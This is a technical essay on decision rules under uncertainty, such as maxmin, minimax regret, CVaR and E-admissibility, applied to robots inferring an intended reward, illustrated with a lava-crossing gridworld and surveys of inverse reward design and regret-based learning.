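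Suppose the robot knows only that the lava weight $w$ lies between $-10$ and $10$, so its credal set contains every distribution on that interval. The safe route is worth $-8$ under all of them. The shortcut could be worth as little as $-15$, so the robot takes the safe route. If $w$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, the shortcut is worth at least $-7$ and the robot crosses. It crosses whenever the lowest mean weight in the set is above $-3$, regardless of the highest mean. A robot whose interval runs from $-10$ to $1{,}000$ therefore also takes the safe route, even though lava could be highly rewarding.

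In return, the robot is guaranteed that its chosen route is worth at least the worst-case value it maximised, provided the designer's true weight lies in the interval. Maximising expected reward under a single prior gives no such guarantee. For example, a robot that gives lava a 2 per cent chance of having weight $-100$ expects $-7$ from the shortcut, but gets $-105$ if the true weight is $-100$.

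### The axioms behind the rule

A guarantee is attractive, but it doesn't show that a sensible agent would rank all its options by their worst case. The best-known argument that one could comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989. They derived the maxmin rule from axioms about preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility.

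They begin with another of Ellsberg's problems. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People tend to be indifferent about which colour to bet on in either urn, but they prefer a bet on urn A to a bet on urn B. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour in urn B has a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, just as they would with urn A. This makes the coin toss better than either bet it combines, because the bets hedge each other.

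The usual independence axiom rules out this preference for mixing. It requires that two acts keep their ranking, including a tie, when the agent mixes both with any third act in the same proportion. A mixture of two equally good bets on urn B would then be no better than either bet alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the axiom with two others. Their acts assign to each state a lottery with known chances, so the mixture $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)h$ gives, in every state, the lottery from $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and the lottery from $h$ otherwise.

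Certainty independence keeps the old axiom only for mixtures with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state:

$$f\succ g\iff \alpha f+(1-\alpha)h\succ\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h\qquad\text{for constant } h,\ 0<\alpha<1.$$

A constant act does equally well in every state, so it cannot hedge against anything. Uncertainty aversion applies to mixtures that can hedge. If $f$ and $g$ are equally good, then $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$ is at least as good as either.

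The remaining axioms are more familiar. The agent ranks all acts without cycles, its ranking is continuous, it never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state, and it isn't indifferent between everything. An agent satisfies all of these conditions exactly when there are a utility $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

$$f\succeq g\iff \min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\int u(g)\,dP .$$

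The agent's choices determine $C$ uniquely, and determine $u$ up to the choice of zero and unit.

The proof starts with constant acts, where certainty independence is just ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies $u$. Every act is as good as some constant act. For an act with the list of utilities $a$ across states, let $I(a)$ be the utility of that constant act. Certainty independence implies that adding a sure bonus $\gamma$ raises $I$ by $\gamma$, and that doubling every utility doubles $I$. Uncertainty aversion then gives $I(a+b)\ge I(a)+I(b)$, the inequality that lower expectations obey. For each list $b$, a separating plane yields a distribution whose expectation equals $I$ at $b$ and is at least $I$ at every other list. So $I(a)$ is the minimum expectation of $a$ over all these distributions.

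Hedging can matter for a robot too. Suppose there is a second 5-step shortcut, across ice. The robot knows that the designer likes one of the two terrains exactly as much as she dislikes the other, by up to 10, but it doesn't know which one she likes. Either shortcut could be worth $-15$. Tossing a coin between them has an expected reward of $-5$ whichever terrain she likes, so a maxmin robot prefers the coin toss to the safe route. An agent with a single prior never gains from tossing a coin, because the toss is worth the average of the two routes' expected rewards, and the better route is worth at least that much.

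A single prior satisfies all of these axioms, since it is the case where $C$ has one member. The two camps therefore differ on whether an agent may value a hedge. Allowing this seems to me a much weaker assumption than the maxmin rule's apparent extreme pessimism would suggest.

 It is also the point a defender of the single prior has to contest.

The theorem covers a single choice. The paradoxes that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe arise when an agent chooses, learns something and chooses again, and the axioms above don't constrain such sequences. The axioms also don't determine how wide $C$ should be. Soares's tennis bettor refuses odds of a billion to one because its set runs from 0 to 1, but an agent with a narrower set satisfies the same axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow $C$ to be read either as the agent's own set of priors or as the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical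 problem. On the second reading, the axioms lead to Wald's criterion of minimising the greatest expected loss, which Wald thought reasonable when the experimenter has no prior or doesn't know it.

### An apprentice and an adversarial reward

The maxmin rule entered reward inference through learning from demonstrations. In an earlier method, Abbeel and Ng had an apprentice match an expert's average feature counts. If reward is a weighted sum of features, equal counts mean equal reward, whatever the weights. The apprentice's performance therefore stays close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly.

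Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the problem into a game. The apprentice picks a policy $\psi$, possibly by randomising, and an adversary picks the reward weights to make the apprentice look as bad as possible beside the expert. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. With $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature counts, the apprentice solves

$$v^*=\max_\psi\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

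The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the adversary moved first. The apprentice could then reply with the best policy for the announced reward, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature, because that policy is better under any non-negative weights.

The algorithm plays the game over many rounds, starting with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature counts with the expert's, and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy did relatively badly. The final policy is to follow one of these policies, chosen at random. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 20 adds about 30 per cent.

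Syed and Schapire tested this in a small driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, and had 1.1 collisions per second. The feature-matching apprentice had the same collision rate, while the worst-case apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit things, and had 2.23 collisions per second. The feature-matching apprentice copied this too, but the worst-case apprentice drove at medium speed and hit nothing. It did the same when it had no expert to learn from.

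These gains come from knowing the sign of each feature, and the robot doesn't know the sign of lava. When a sign is unknown, Syed and Schapire advise listing both the feature and its negative. The adversary can then cancel them by putting half the weight on each, which drops $v^*$ to zero. Any policy that crosses more or less lava than the expert did now risks doing worse than the expert, so the robot never crosses lava if the expert never did.

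The approach is still in use. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also uses partial knowledge of an unknown reward to outperform an expert, in environments described with causal diagrams.

### The inverse reward design planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined worst-case planning with inference from a designed reward in 2017. Their robot draws a sample of weight lists $w_1,\dots,w_n$ from its posterior and plans against the worst of them. It can take the worst case once for a whole trajectory, or separately at each step:

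$$\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi\ \sum_{s\in\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

The per-step version is more cautious because the worst case at each step can come from a different sample. For example, suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, which have weights of $10$ and $-10$ under one sample and $-10$ and $10$ under the other. Over the whole trajectory, the two cells add up to zero under both samples, but taking the worst case at each step gives $-10$ for each cell, a total of $-20$.

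Per-step planning is also much easier, because each state gets its own worst-case reward and an ordinary planner can then plan with those rewards. The worst-case reward for a whole trajectory can't be split up by state, so it needs a different method. Planning under uncertain dynamics has a similar divide. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains how "rectangularity" assumptions, which let the worst case vary independently from state to state, make efficient planning possible.

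The planner starts from a single prior rather than an explicitly specified credal set, and the number of samples determines how cautious it is. Suppose the posterior gives lava a 2 per cent chance of having weight $-100$ and a 98 per cent chance of being harmless. Ten samples will include the bad weight 18 per cent of the time, and a hundred will include it 87 per cent of the time. The robot goes round the lava if any sample has the bad weight, and otherwise crosses it.

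Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the planner in Lavaland, a gridworld with target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two of the four conditions, the robot could identify each terrain directly. One of these introduced lava at test time. The other gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. In the two harder conditions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50-dimensional observations whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer specified her reward either by regression on those observations or through a classifier trained on grass, dirt and target.

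The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designed reward literally, and it avoided lava reliably when given direct terrain indicators. The classifier condition was much harder for every method because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case per step was substantially more robust than taking it per trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the per-trajectory method needs a single sample that contains the worst case for every type of cell. The planner also has to measure rewards from a reference point, and the choice of point affects its behaviour.

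The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for the maxmin rule. First, it compares the cautious robot with a literal one, but not with a robot that makes the same inference and then plans with the mean reward, so it can't separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of inference. Second, the unknown terrain in Lavaland is always bad, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that their robot also avoids unknown good things, "like a giant pot of gold". They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to fixing this.

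*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) pursued that idea. Its agent meets new environments in batches, asks a person which of several candidate reward functions works best in each, and updates its beliefs before the next batch. In the meantime it plans cautiously, using either the worst sampled reward in each state or the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. The caution lasts only until the person answers, so a robot that learns that lava is harmless can start to cross it.

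### Risk aversion as a worst case

Penalising variance and planning for the worst of a few samples look like forms of risk aversion under a single prior. One common kind of risk aversion has an exact link to maxmin over a set of priors.

Let $Z$ be the reward of a policy, which is uncertain because the weights are, and let $p$ be a single prior. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$, is the average of $Z$ over its worst $\alpha$-fraction of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary expectation, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. The link is that

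$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ E_p[\xi Z]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac1\alpha,\quad E_p[\xi]=1 .$$

Here $\xi$ stands for a reweighting of outcomes, not a trajectory. Each permitted $\xi$ turns $p$ into a distribution under which no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under $p$. The right-hand side is therefore a lower expectation over a credal set built around $p$.

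To see why the equality holds, suppose that $Z$ has a continuous distribution, and let $z$ be the value that $Z$ falls below with probability $\alpha$. Let $\xi^*$ be $1/\alpha$ when $Z\le z$ and zero otherwise. This puts all the probability on the worst tail, as *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also notes, and so $E_p[\xi^*Z]$ is the tail average. Now take any other permitted $\xi$. In the tail, $\xi-\xi^*$ and $Z-z$ are both zero or negative. Outside it, both are zero or positive. Their product is never negative, so

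$$E_p[(\xi-\xi^*)(Z-z)]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Since $\xi$ and $\xi^*$ have the same mean, the term in $z$ vanishes, leaving $E_p[\xi Z]\ge E_p[\xi^*Z]$. No permitted reweighting does worse than $\xi^*$.

The result is old in finance. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) used it for sequential planning, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the tail average as an expectation under a worst-case perturbed distribution.

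Under the prior that gives lava a 2 per cent chance of weight $-100$, a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. A robot that averages reward over only the worst half of outcomes values the shortcut at $-9$ and goes round. It behaves like a maxmin robot whose priors range from a 0 to a 4 per cent chance of harm, because $\alpha=1/2$ allows the 2 per cent to double. The robot switches routes at $\alpha=2/3$, where the largest chance of harm in the set is 3 per cent.

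So a cautious Bayesian and a maxmin agent can be the same agent under two descriptions. This weakens the objection that risk aversion counts the designer's caution twice, because on the maxmin description the tail average reflects doubt about the 2 per cent rather than dislike of disaster.

The link also helps with Soares's Game of Drawers, where a maxmin player guards against the choice of box but not against the contents of the drawer. A player who thinks the boxes equally likely and averages over the worst half of all outcomes values drawer A at $-\$1{,}000$ and drawer B at $\$2$, so she opens B. Her set of distributions covers the box and the drawer together, so she doesn't draw an arbitrary line between them.

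But because the set is made by reweighting $p$, any outcome with zero probability under $p$ has zero probability under every prior in the set. If $p$ gives no probability to harmful lava, the robot crosses for every $\alpha$.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans against the worst case throughout its life while it learns. The agent has a prior over a countable class of world-models. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far, so the agent doesn't assume that any situation will recur. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

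1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$, such as 95 per cent.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over those models. This return is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, along with one model of a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
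5. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The mentor is there because a pessimistic agent doesn't explore, so without a demonstration it might never learn that an unfamiliar action is harmless.

Unlike the set behind the tail average, the set in step 2 drops improbable models however bad they are, and it ignores the probabilities of those it keeps. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that lava is harmful. With $\beta=0.95$, the set contains only the harmless model, whose probability of 98 per cent is enough by itself, and the robot crosses. With $\beta=0.99$, the set contains both models, and the robot plans as if the lava were certain to be harmful.

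Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened. For any class of events up to a given complexity, designers can choose the class of world-models so that, for each such event, a high enough $\beta$ makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it. They don't have to know which event to worry about.

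A simplified argument shows how this can work. Suppose the agent could cause some event with a single action, and a "doom" model agrees with the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, the two models predict observations equally well, so evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true model never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, so the same bound holds for the doom model until the event happens. If the doom model has prior weight $q$, any $\beta$ of at least $1-\delta q$ then keeps it in the set. An action that causes the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers to the mentor when the worst-case value is zero.

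If the doom model has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.99995. An agent that cautious keeps many other doom models in its set, including models in which something wonderful but unprecedented leads to disaster, so it will leave the pot of gold alone until the mentor picks one up.

All of these results assume that the agent's class contains the true environment and that the prior gives it positive weight. The performance results make the same assumption about the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class broad enough to make the assumption about the environment harmless, such as all world-models that are computable in a suitable sense. Nobody can run an agent with such a broad class, and they offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

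The agent also observes its reward at every step, whereas a robot inferring the intended reward never observes that reward. If the designed reward for lava is wrong, observing it doesn't correct the error. The safety theorem is more relevant to the lava problem than the performance results are, because it depends on what the agent has never seen anyone do, not on whether the reward signal is right.

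### Pessimism about human comparisons

People can also supply evidence about the reward by comparing pairs of trajectories. The usual model makes a person more likely to prefer the trajectory with the higher intended reward:

$$P(\xi\ \text{preferred to}\ \xi')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-w^*\cdot(\phi(\xi)-\phi(\xi'))\big)} .$$

A statistician computes the best-fitting weights $\hat w$ from the answers. An agent that plans with $\hat w$ directly searches through many policies and is likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in $\hat w$. A pessimistic agent instead keeps a confidence set of all the weights that fit the answers reasonably well.

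Write $x_j$ for the difference in features between the two trajectories in comparison $j$, and let $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. A standard confidence set is

$$C=\{\,w:(w-\hat w)^\top\Sigma\,(w-\hat w)\le b^2\,\}.$$

If the model of human choice is right and the true weights are bounded, a suitable $b$ ensures that $C$ contains $w^*$ with high probability. Let $d(\pi)$ be the difference in average features between a policy $\pi$ and a trusted reference policy. The worst-case advantage of $\pi$ over the reference policy is then

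$$\min_{w\in C}w\cdot d(\pi)=\hat w\cdot d(\pi)-b\,\lVert d(\pi)\rVert,\qquad \lVert d\rVert=\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}.$$

Pessimism amounts to a penalty, which is large when $\pi$ departs from the reference policy in ways that nobody has compared.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest worst-case advantage. If $C$ contains $w^*$, the true advantage of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case advantage, which is at least the worst-case advantage of any other policy $\pi$. The worst-case advantage of $\pi$ is at most $2b\lVert d(\pi)\rVert$ below its true advantage, so the true advantage of $\hat\pi$ is at most $2b\lVert d(\pi)\rVert$ below that of $\pi$.

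This bound is the best argument for pessimism here. It is small if the comparisons cover $\pi$, meaning that people have compared trajectories that differ in the ways $\pi$ differs from the reference policy. The comparisons don't need to cover every policy the agent might consider. For an agent that plans with $\hat w$, the same reasoning gives a bound that also includes $\lVert d\rVert$ for the policy the agent chooses, and nothing keeps that term small.

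Suppose the safe route is the reference policy, the robot knows that each step lowers its reward by 1, and the estimated lava weight is $-1$. The shortcut then has an estimated advantage of 2. If people have judged $n$ pairs that differ only by one lava cell, the penalty is about $b/\sqrt n$. With $b=10$, the robot takes the shortcut once it has more than 25 such comparisons. With no comparisons, the penalty is $b/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant the statistician chose. The coverage condition then fails for the shortcut, so the guarantee no longer limits how much the robot might lose by staying on the safe route.

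A confidence set can therefore replace the prior for features that people have compared, but not for features they haven't been asked about, such as lava. Some recent work instead builds the set from the designed reward. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains agents against the worst reward among those that correlate with the designed one to a given degree.

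## The case for regret and for unranked options

A maxmin robot goes round a cell of lava that could be worth anything from $-10$ to $1{,}000$. Someone can accept the set of priors and still think this a bad decision, because the robot risks missing out on 1,003 to avoid losing 7. Minimax regret is a rule that compares options by losses of this kind. Other critics object that maxmin ranks options even when the priors disagree about them, and they prefer rules that leave those options unranked.

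### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy under a given reward is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that reward. If $W$ is the set of candidate weights, the minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\min_\pi\ \max_{w\in W}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\,w\cdot\mu(\pi')-w\cdot\mu(\pi)\Big].$$

Suppose the lava weight $w$ lies between $-10$ and $10$. The regret of crossing is largest at $w=-10$, where crossing is worth $-15$ and going round is worth $-8$, a difference of 7. The regret of going round is largest at $w=10$, where crossing is worth $5$ and going round is still worth $-8$, a difference of 13. A robot that minimizes its largest regret therefore crosses. If $w$ lies between $-10$ and $0$, the largest regrets are 7 for crossing and 3 for going round, so the robot goes round.

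Under minimax regret, for any interval that contains $-3$, the robot crosses exactly when the midpoint is above $-3$. With only two routes, a single uniform prior over the interval leads to the same choice, so giving up the single prior gains little. The two rules differ when the robot can randomise. With weights from $-10$ to $10$, a robot that crosses with probability 0.65 has a largest regret of 4.55, which is lower than for either route alone.

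When the robot has a credal set instead of a list of weights, regret can be defined in two ways. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, compare each act with the best act for the true state, and average the shortfall under each prior. The alternative compares each policy with the best one for someone who knows the right prior but not the state. Suppose the chance that lava has weight $-100$, rather than zero, is between 2 and 3.5 per cent. On Halpern and Leung's definition, the maximum expected regret is 3.4 for crossing and 2.9 for going round, so the robot goes round. On the other definition, it is 0.5 for crossing and 1 for going round, so the robot crosses.

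### Zero points and menus

Regret has a practical advantage for reward inference, because evidence about what a designer prefers doesn't fix the zero point of her reward. Suppose the two candidates for the lava weight are $-10$ and $10$, and someone adds 20 to the value of every route under the first candidate only. The same route is still best under each candidate, by the same margin. But the worst case is now $5$ for the shortcut and still $-8$ for the safe route, so a maxmin robot switches from the safe route to the shortcut. The maximum regrets are still 7 for the shortcut and 13 for the safe route. This is why the inverse reward design planner needs a reference point and a regret-based planner doesn't.

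However, regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving all the rewards under the second candidate reduces the regret of going round from 13 to 6.5, so the robot changes its route.

Minimax regret also depends on the menu of available options. Suppose $w$ lies between $-10$ and $2$. The largest regret is 7 for the shortcut and 5 for going round, so the robot goes round. Now add a third route that takes 6 steps and crosses four lava cells. At $w=2$ this route is worth $2$, which raises the largest regret of going round to 10. The largest regret of the shortcut stays at 7, and that of the third route is 38. Adding the third route therefore makes the robot switch from going round to the shortcut, even though it doesn't take the third route.

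*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar case and notes that it cannot arise under maxmin, where each option's score depends on that option alone. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that has the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice once someone adds a suitable new option. Switching to another rule based on regrets leaves the same kind of menu dependence, unless the new rule amounts to minimising expected cost under some probabilities.

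A weaker condition does hold. Under the axioms that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts from the economist Jörg Stoye, new options cannot switch the choice from one old option to another if, in every state, some old option is still among the best. This condition does not cover adding the four-cell route, which is strictly the best route when $w=2$. An AI system's menu consists of whatever policies its planner considers, so a more thorough search could reverse its choice between two routes it had already compared.

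### Asking questions that reduce regret

Minimax regret can give an agent a reason to gather information when maxmin gives it none. Halpern and Leung describe a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one or ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and $-10{,}000$ if ten are. Going back is worth 0. The robot can also open the box before deciding, which reduces its payoff by 4,999. A maxmin robot goes back. A robot that minimises regret opens the box, because its regret is 4,999 in either case, while either of the other choices could leave it with a regret of 10,000.

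The same happens with lava. Suppose its weight is between $-10$ and $10$, and asking the designer about it lowers the reward by 1. A robot that asks has a regret of exactly 1 whatever she answers. A maxmin robot never asks, because after the worst answer it would still take the safe route and get $-9$ instead of $-8$.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built a method for questioning users on this basis. They assume the agent knows the dynamics but knows only that the reward function lies in a bounded set $\mathcal R$, described by linear constraints. The constraints can come from a user's initial bounds, her answers or her observed behaviour. The agent computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret over $\mathcal R$. If that regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$, whichever reward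 in $\mathcal R$ is true.

The computation is a game against an adversary who picks both a reward function and the best policy for it. The agent starts with a few such pairs and finds the policy that minimises its maximum regret against them. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list and solves the problem again, until no new pair increases the regret. The search takes a lot of computation because the adversary has to use one reward function throughout, so the agent can't split the problem into separate time steps as it can with maxmin. Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly, but an approximation came well within 10 per cent of the exact regret on average.

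Each question to the user is whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least $b$, the midpoint of its current interval. Either answer halves the interval. One simple strategy is to ask about the widest interval. The better strategy is to multiply each interval's width by how often the agent's current policy, or the adversary's, takes that action in that state, which rules out questions about rewards that neither policy would collect.

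In the lava example, the robot first asks whether $w$ is at least zero. If it is, crossing has no regret and the robot can stop asking, even though $w$ could still be anything from 0 to 10. If it isn't, the robot asks whether $w$ is at least $-5$.

Regan and Boutilier tested the strategies on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. The better strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width, compared with 16 per cent for the widest-interval strategy. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The agent had asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs, whereas questions chosen with the maxmin policy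 covered 68 per cent. Regret-based questions even led to better worst-case values than maxmin-based ones, except at the very start.

The simulated users always answered correctly, and the true reward always lay within the initial bounds. Under those conditions, the results are good evidence that regret identifies which questions matter. They are weaker evidence about what an agent should do when it can't ask questions.

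### Training agents against their largest regret

An agent that learns from demonstrations has no one to question. Inverse reinforcement learning usually settles on the single reward function that best fits the expert's behaviour, and this may be the wrong one. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, keep every reward function $r$ that fits the demonstrations to at least a chosen degree $\delta$. They train a "protagonist" policy to minimise its largest regret over this set $R_\delta$:

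$$\min_{\pi_P}\ \max_{r\in R_\delta}\Big[\max_{\pi_A}U_r(\pi_A)-U_r(\pi_P)\Big],$$

where $U_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $r$. The "antagonist" $\pi_A$ stands in for the best policy under the current reward. Training alternates between three steps. The antagonist learns to do well under the current reward, the protagonist does the same (partly from the antagonist's experience), and then the algorithm changes the reward to widen the gap between them. A penalty keeps the reward from drifting away from the demonstrations.

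In one small example, a policy succeeds if it visits each of two states with probability at least one half. The candidate rewards are mixtures of a reward for the first state and a reward for the second. The best-fitting mixture puts all its weight on the first reward, and a policy trained on it reaches the second state less than a quarter of the time. The protagonist succeeds once $\delta$ is low enough to include more even mixtures.

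Zhou and Li prove that the protagonist succeeds at the task under certain conditions, mainly that some policy has small regret under every reward in the set. No policy can meet this condition if the set contains a reward function and its negative. Lava comes close to that case. With weights between $-10$ and $10$, even a robot that randomises can't guarantee a regret below 4.55.

In maze tasks with ten demonstrations, the method learned good policies from fewer samples than GAIL and VAIL, two standard imitation methods. It also outperformed them when the training mazes had a different layout from the expert's. On a simulated running task, it matched them in half as many iterations. None of the baselines uses a set of rewards, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of using regret from the benefit of using a set.

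Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study goals that training leaves ambiguous. A mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is elsewhere in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner can be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary who picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep giving such a mouse mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Since the policy sees the maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any mixture of mazes it later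 meets.

Ordinary training on random mazes taught the mouse the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. The regret-based methods taught it the right goal when only 1 per cent did. They were less reliable on a harder task with keys and chests, where one did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its estimate of the best achievable return was inaccurate.

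This work uses a set of environments rather than rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the trainers have a reliable reward signal for the true goal, even in rare mazes, and point out that real reward functions may be wrong in those rare cases. Their method could bring lava into the training data, but the designer would still have to know what she thinks of it.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the uncertainty in the reward. A language model learns from a reward model, a designed reward shaped by people's comparisons. For each prompt, an adversary may change the reward model's scores by a total of up to $\delta$. Suppose there are two responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and $\delta=2$. A maxmin policy picks each response half the time, because spreading its choices limits how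 far the adversary can lower its expected score. A policy that minimises regret picks the higher-scoring response three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy always does at least as well as the maxmin policy under the true reward.

The test used a model with half a billion parameters. Improvement was measured by a separate reward model that played no part in training, rather than by people. The best version of the regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common training algorithm that simply optimises the original scores, and 0.79 for the maxmin method. Optimising worst-case value therefore did worse here than ignoring the uncertainty. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, well above maxmin but below GRPO, so the gain over ordinary training depended on further refinements,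 including a $\delta$ that grew as the model moved away from its starting point.

The idea may extend to sets built in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* suggests minimax regret for designers who are unsure how closely the designed reward correlates with the intended one.

### Rules that leave options unranked

Maxmin and minimax regret both turn a set of priors into a single choice. Levi thought that an agent with indeterminate beliefs should often have indeterminate preferences too. His rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. If $G_\pi$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$, then $\pi$ is E-admissible when

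$$\text{for some } p\in\mathcal P,\quad E_p[G_\pi]\ge E_p[G_{\pi'}]\ \text{ for every } \pi'.$$

The statistician Peter Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some particular rival beats it under every prior. So $\pi$ is maximal when

$$\underline E(G_{\pi'}-G_\pi)\le 0\ \text{ for every } \pi'.$$

As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, an option is maximal if it does at least as well as each alternative under some prior in the set, and that prior can differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility requires a single prior under which the option does at least as well as every alternative. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may not be E-admissible.

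*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected gain | Maxmin | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | no | yes | yes |
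| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | no | no | no |

Bet 5 is the maxmin choice. No other single bet beats it at every chance of heads, but for each chance of heads, at least one other bet is better. Troffaes uses this bet to argue for E-admissibility. Choosing bet 2 with probability 20 per cent and bet 3 with probability 80 per cent has an expected gain of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, compared with 2.35 for bet 5. If the agent can randomise, maximality rejects bet 5 too, and the two rules agree. They also agree whenever there are only two options.

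In the lava example, suppose the mean lava weight ranges from $-10$ to $10$ across the priors. Some of these means are above $-3$ and some are below, so both routes are E-admissible and maximal. The 9-step detour is neither E-admissible nor maximal. If the means ranged only from $-2$ to $2$, crossing would be the only option allowed under either rule.

Under these rules, unlike under maxmin, narrowing the set of priors never leaves more options open. They also avoid the odd reversal with the four-cell route, because an option that is not best under any prior can't become best under one when the menu grows.

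### Acting on unranked options

When the rule leaves two routes unranked, the robot can ask the designer which to take. The missing ranking shows that the robot's priors disagree, so the choice would depend on something its evidence hasn't settled. A single prior doesn't reveal this. With a mean lava weight of $-2$, the robot crosses the lava whether that figure comes from a thousand observations or from a default setting.

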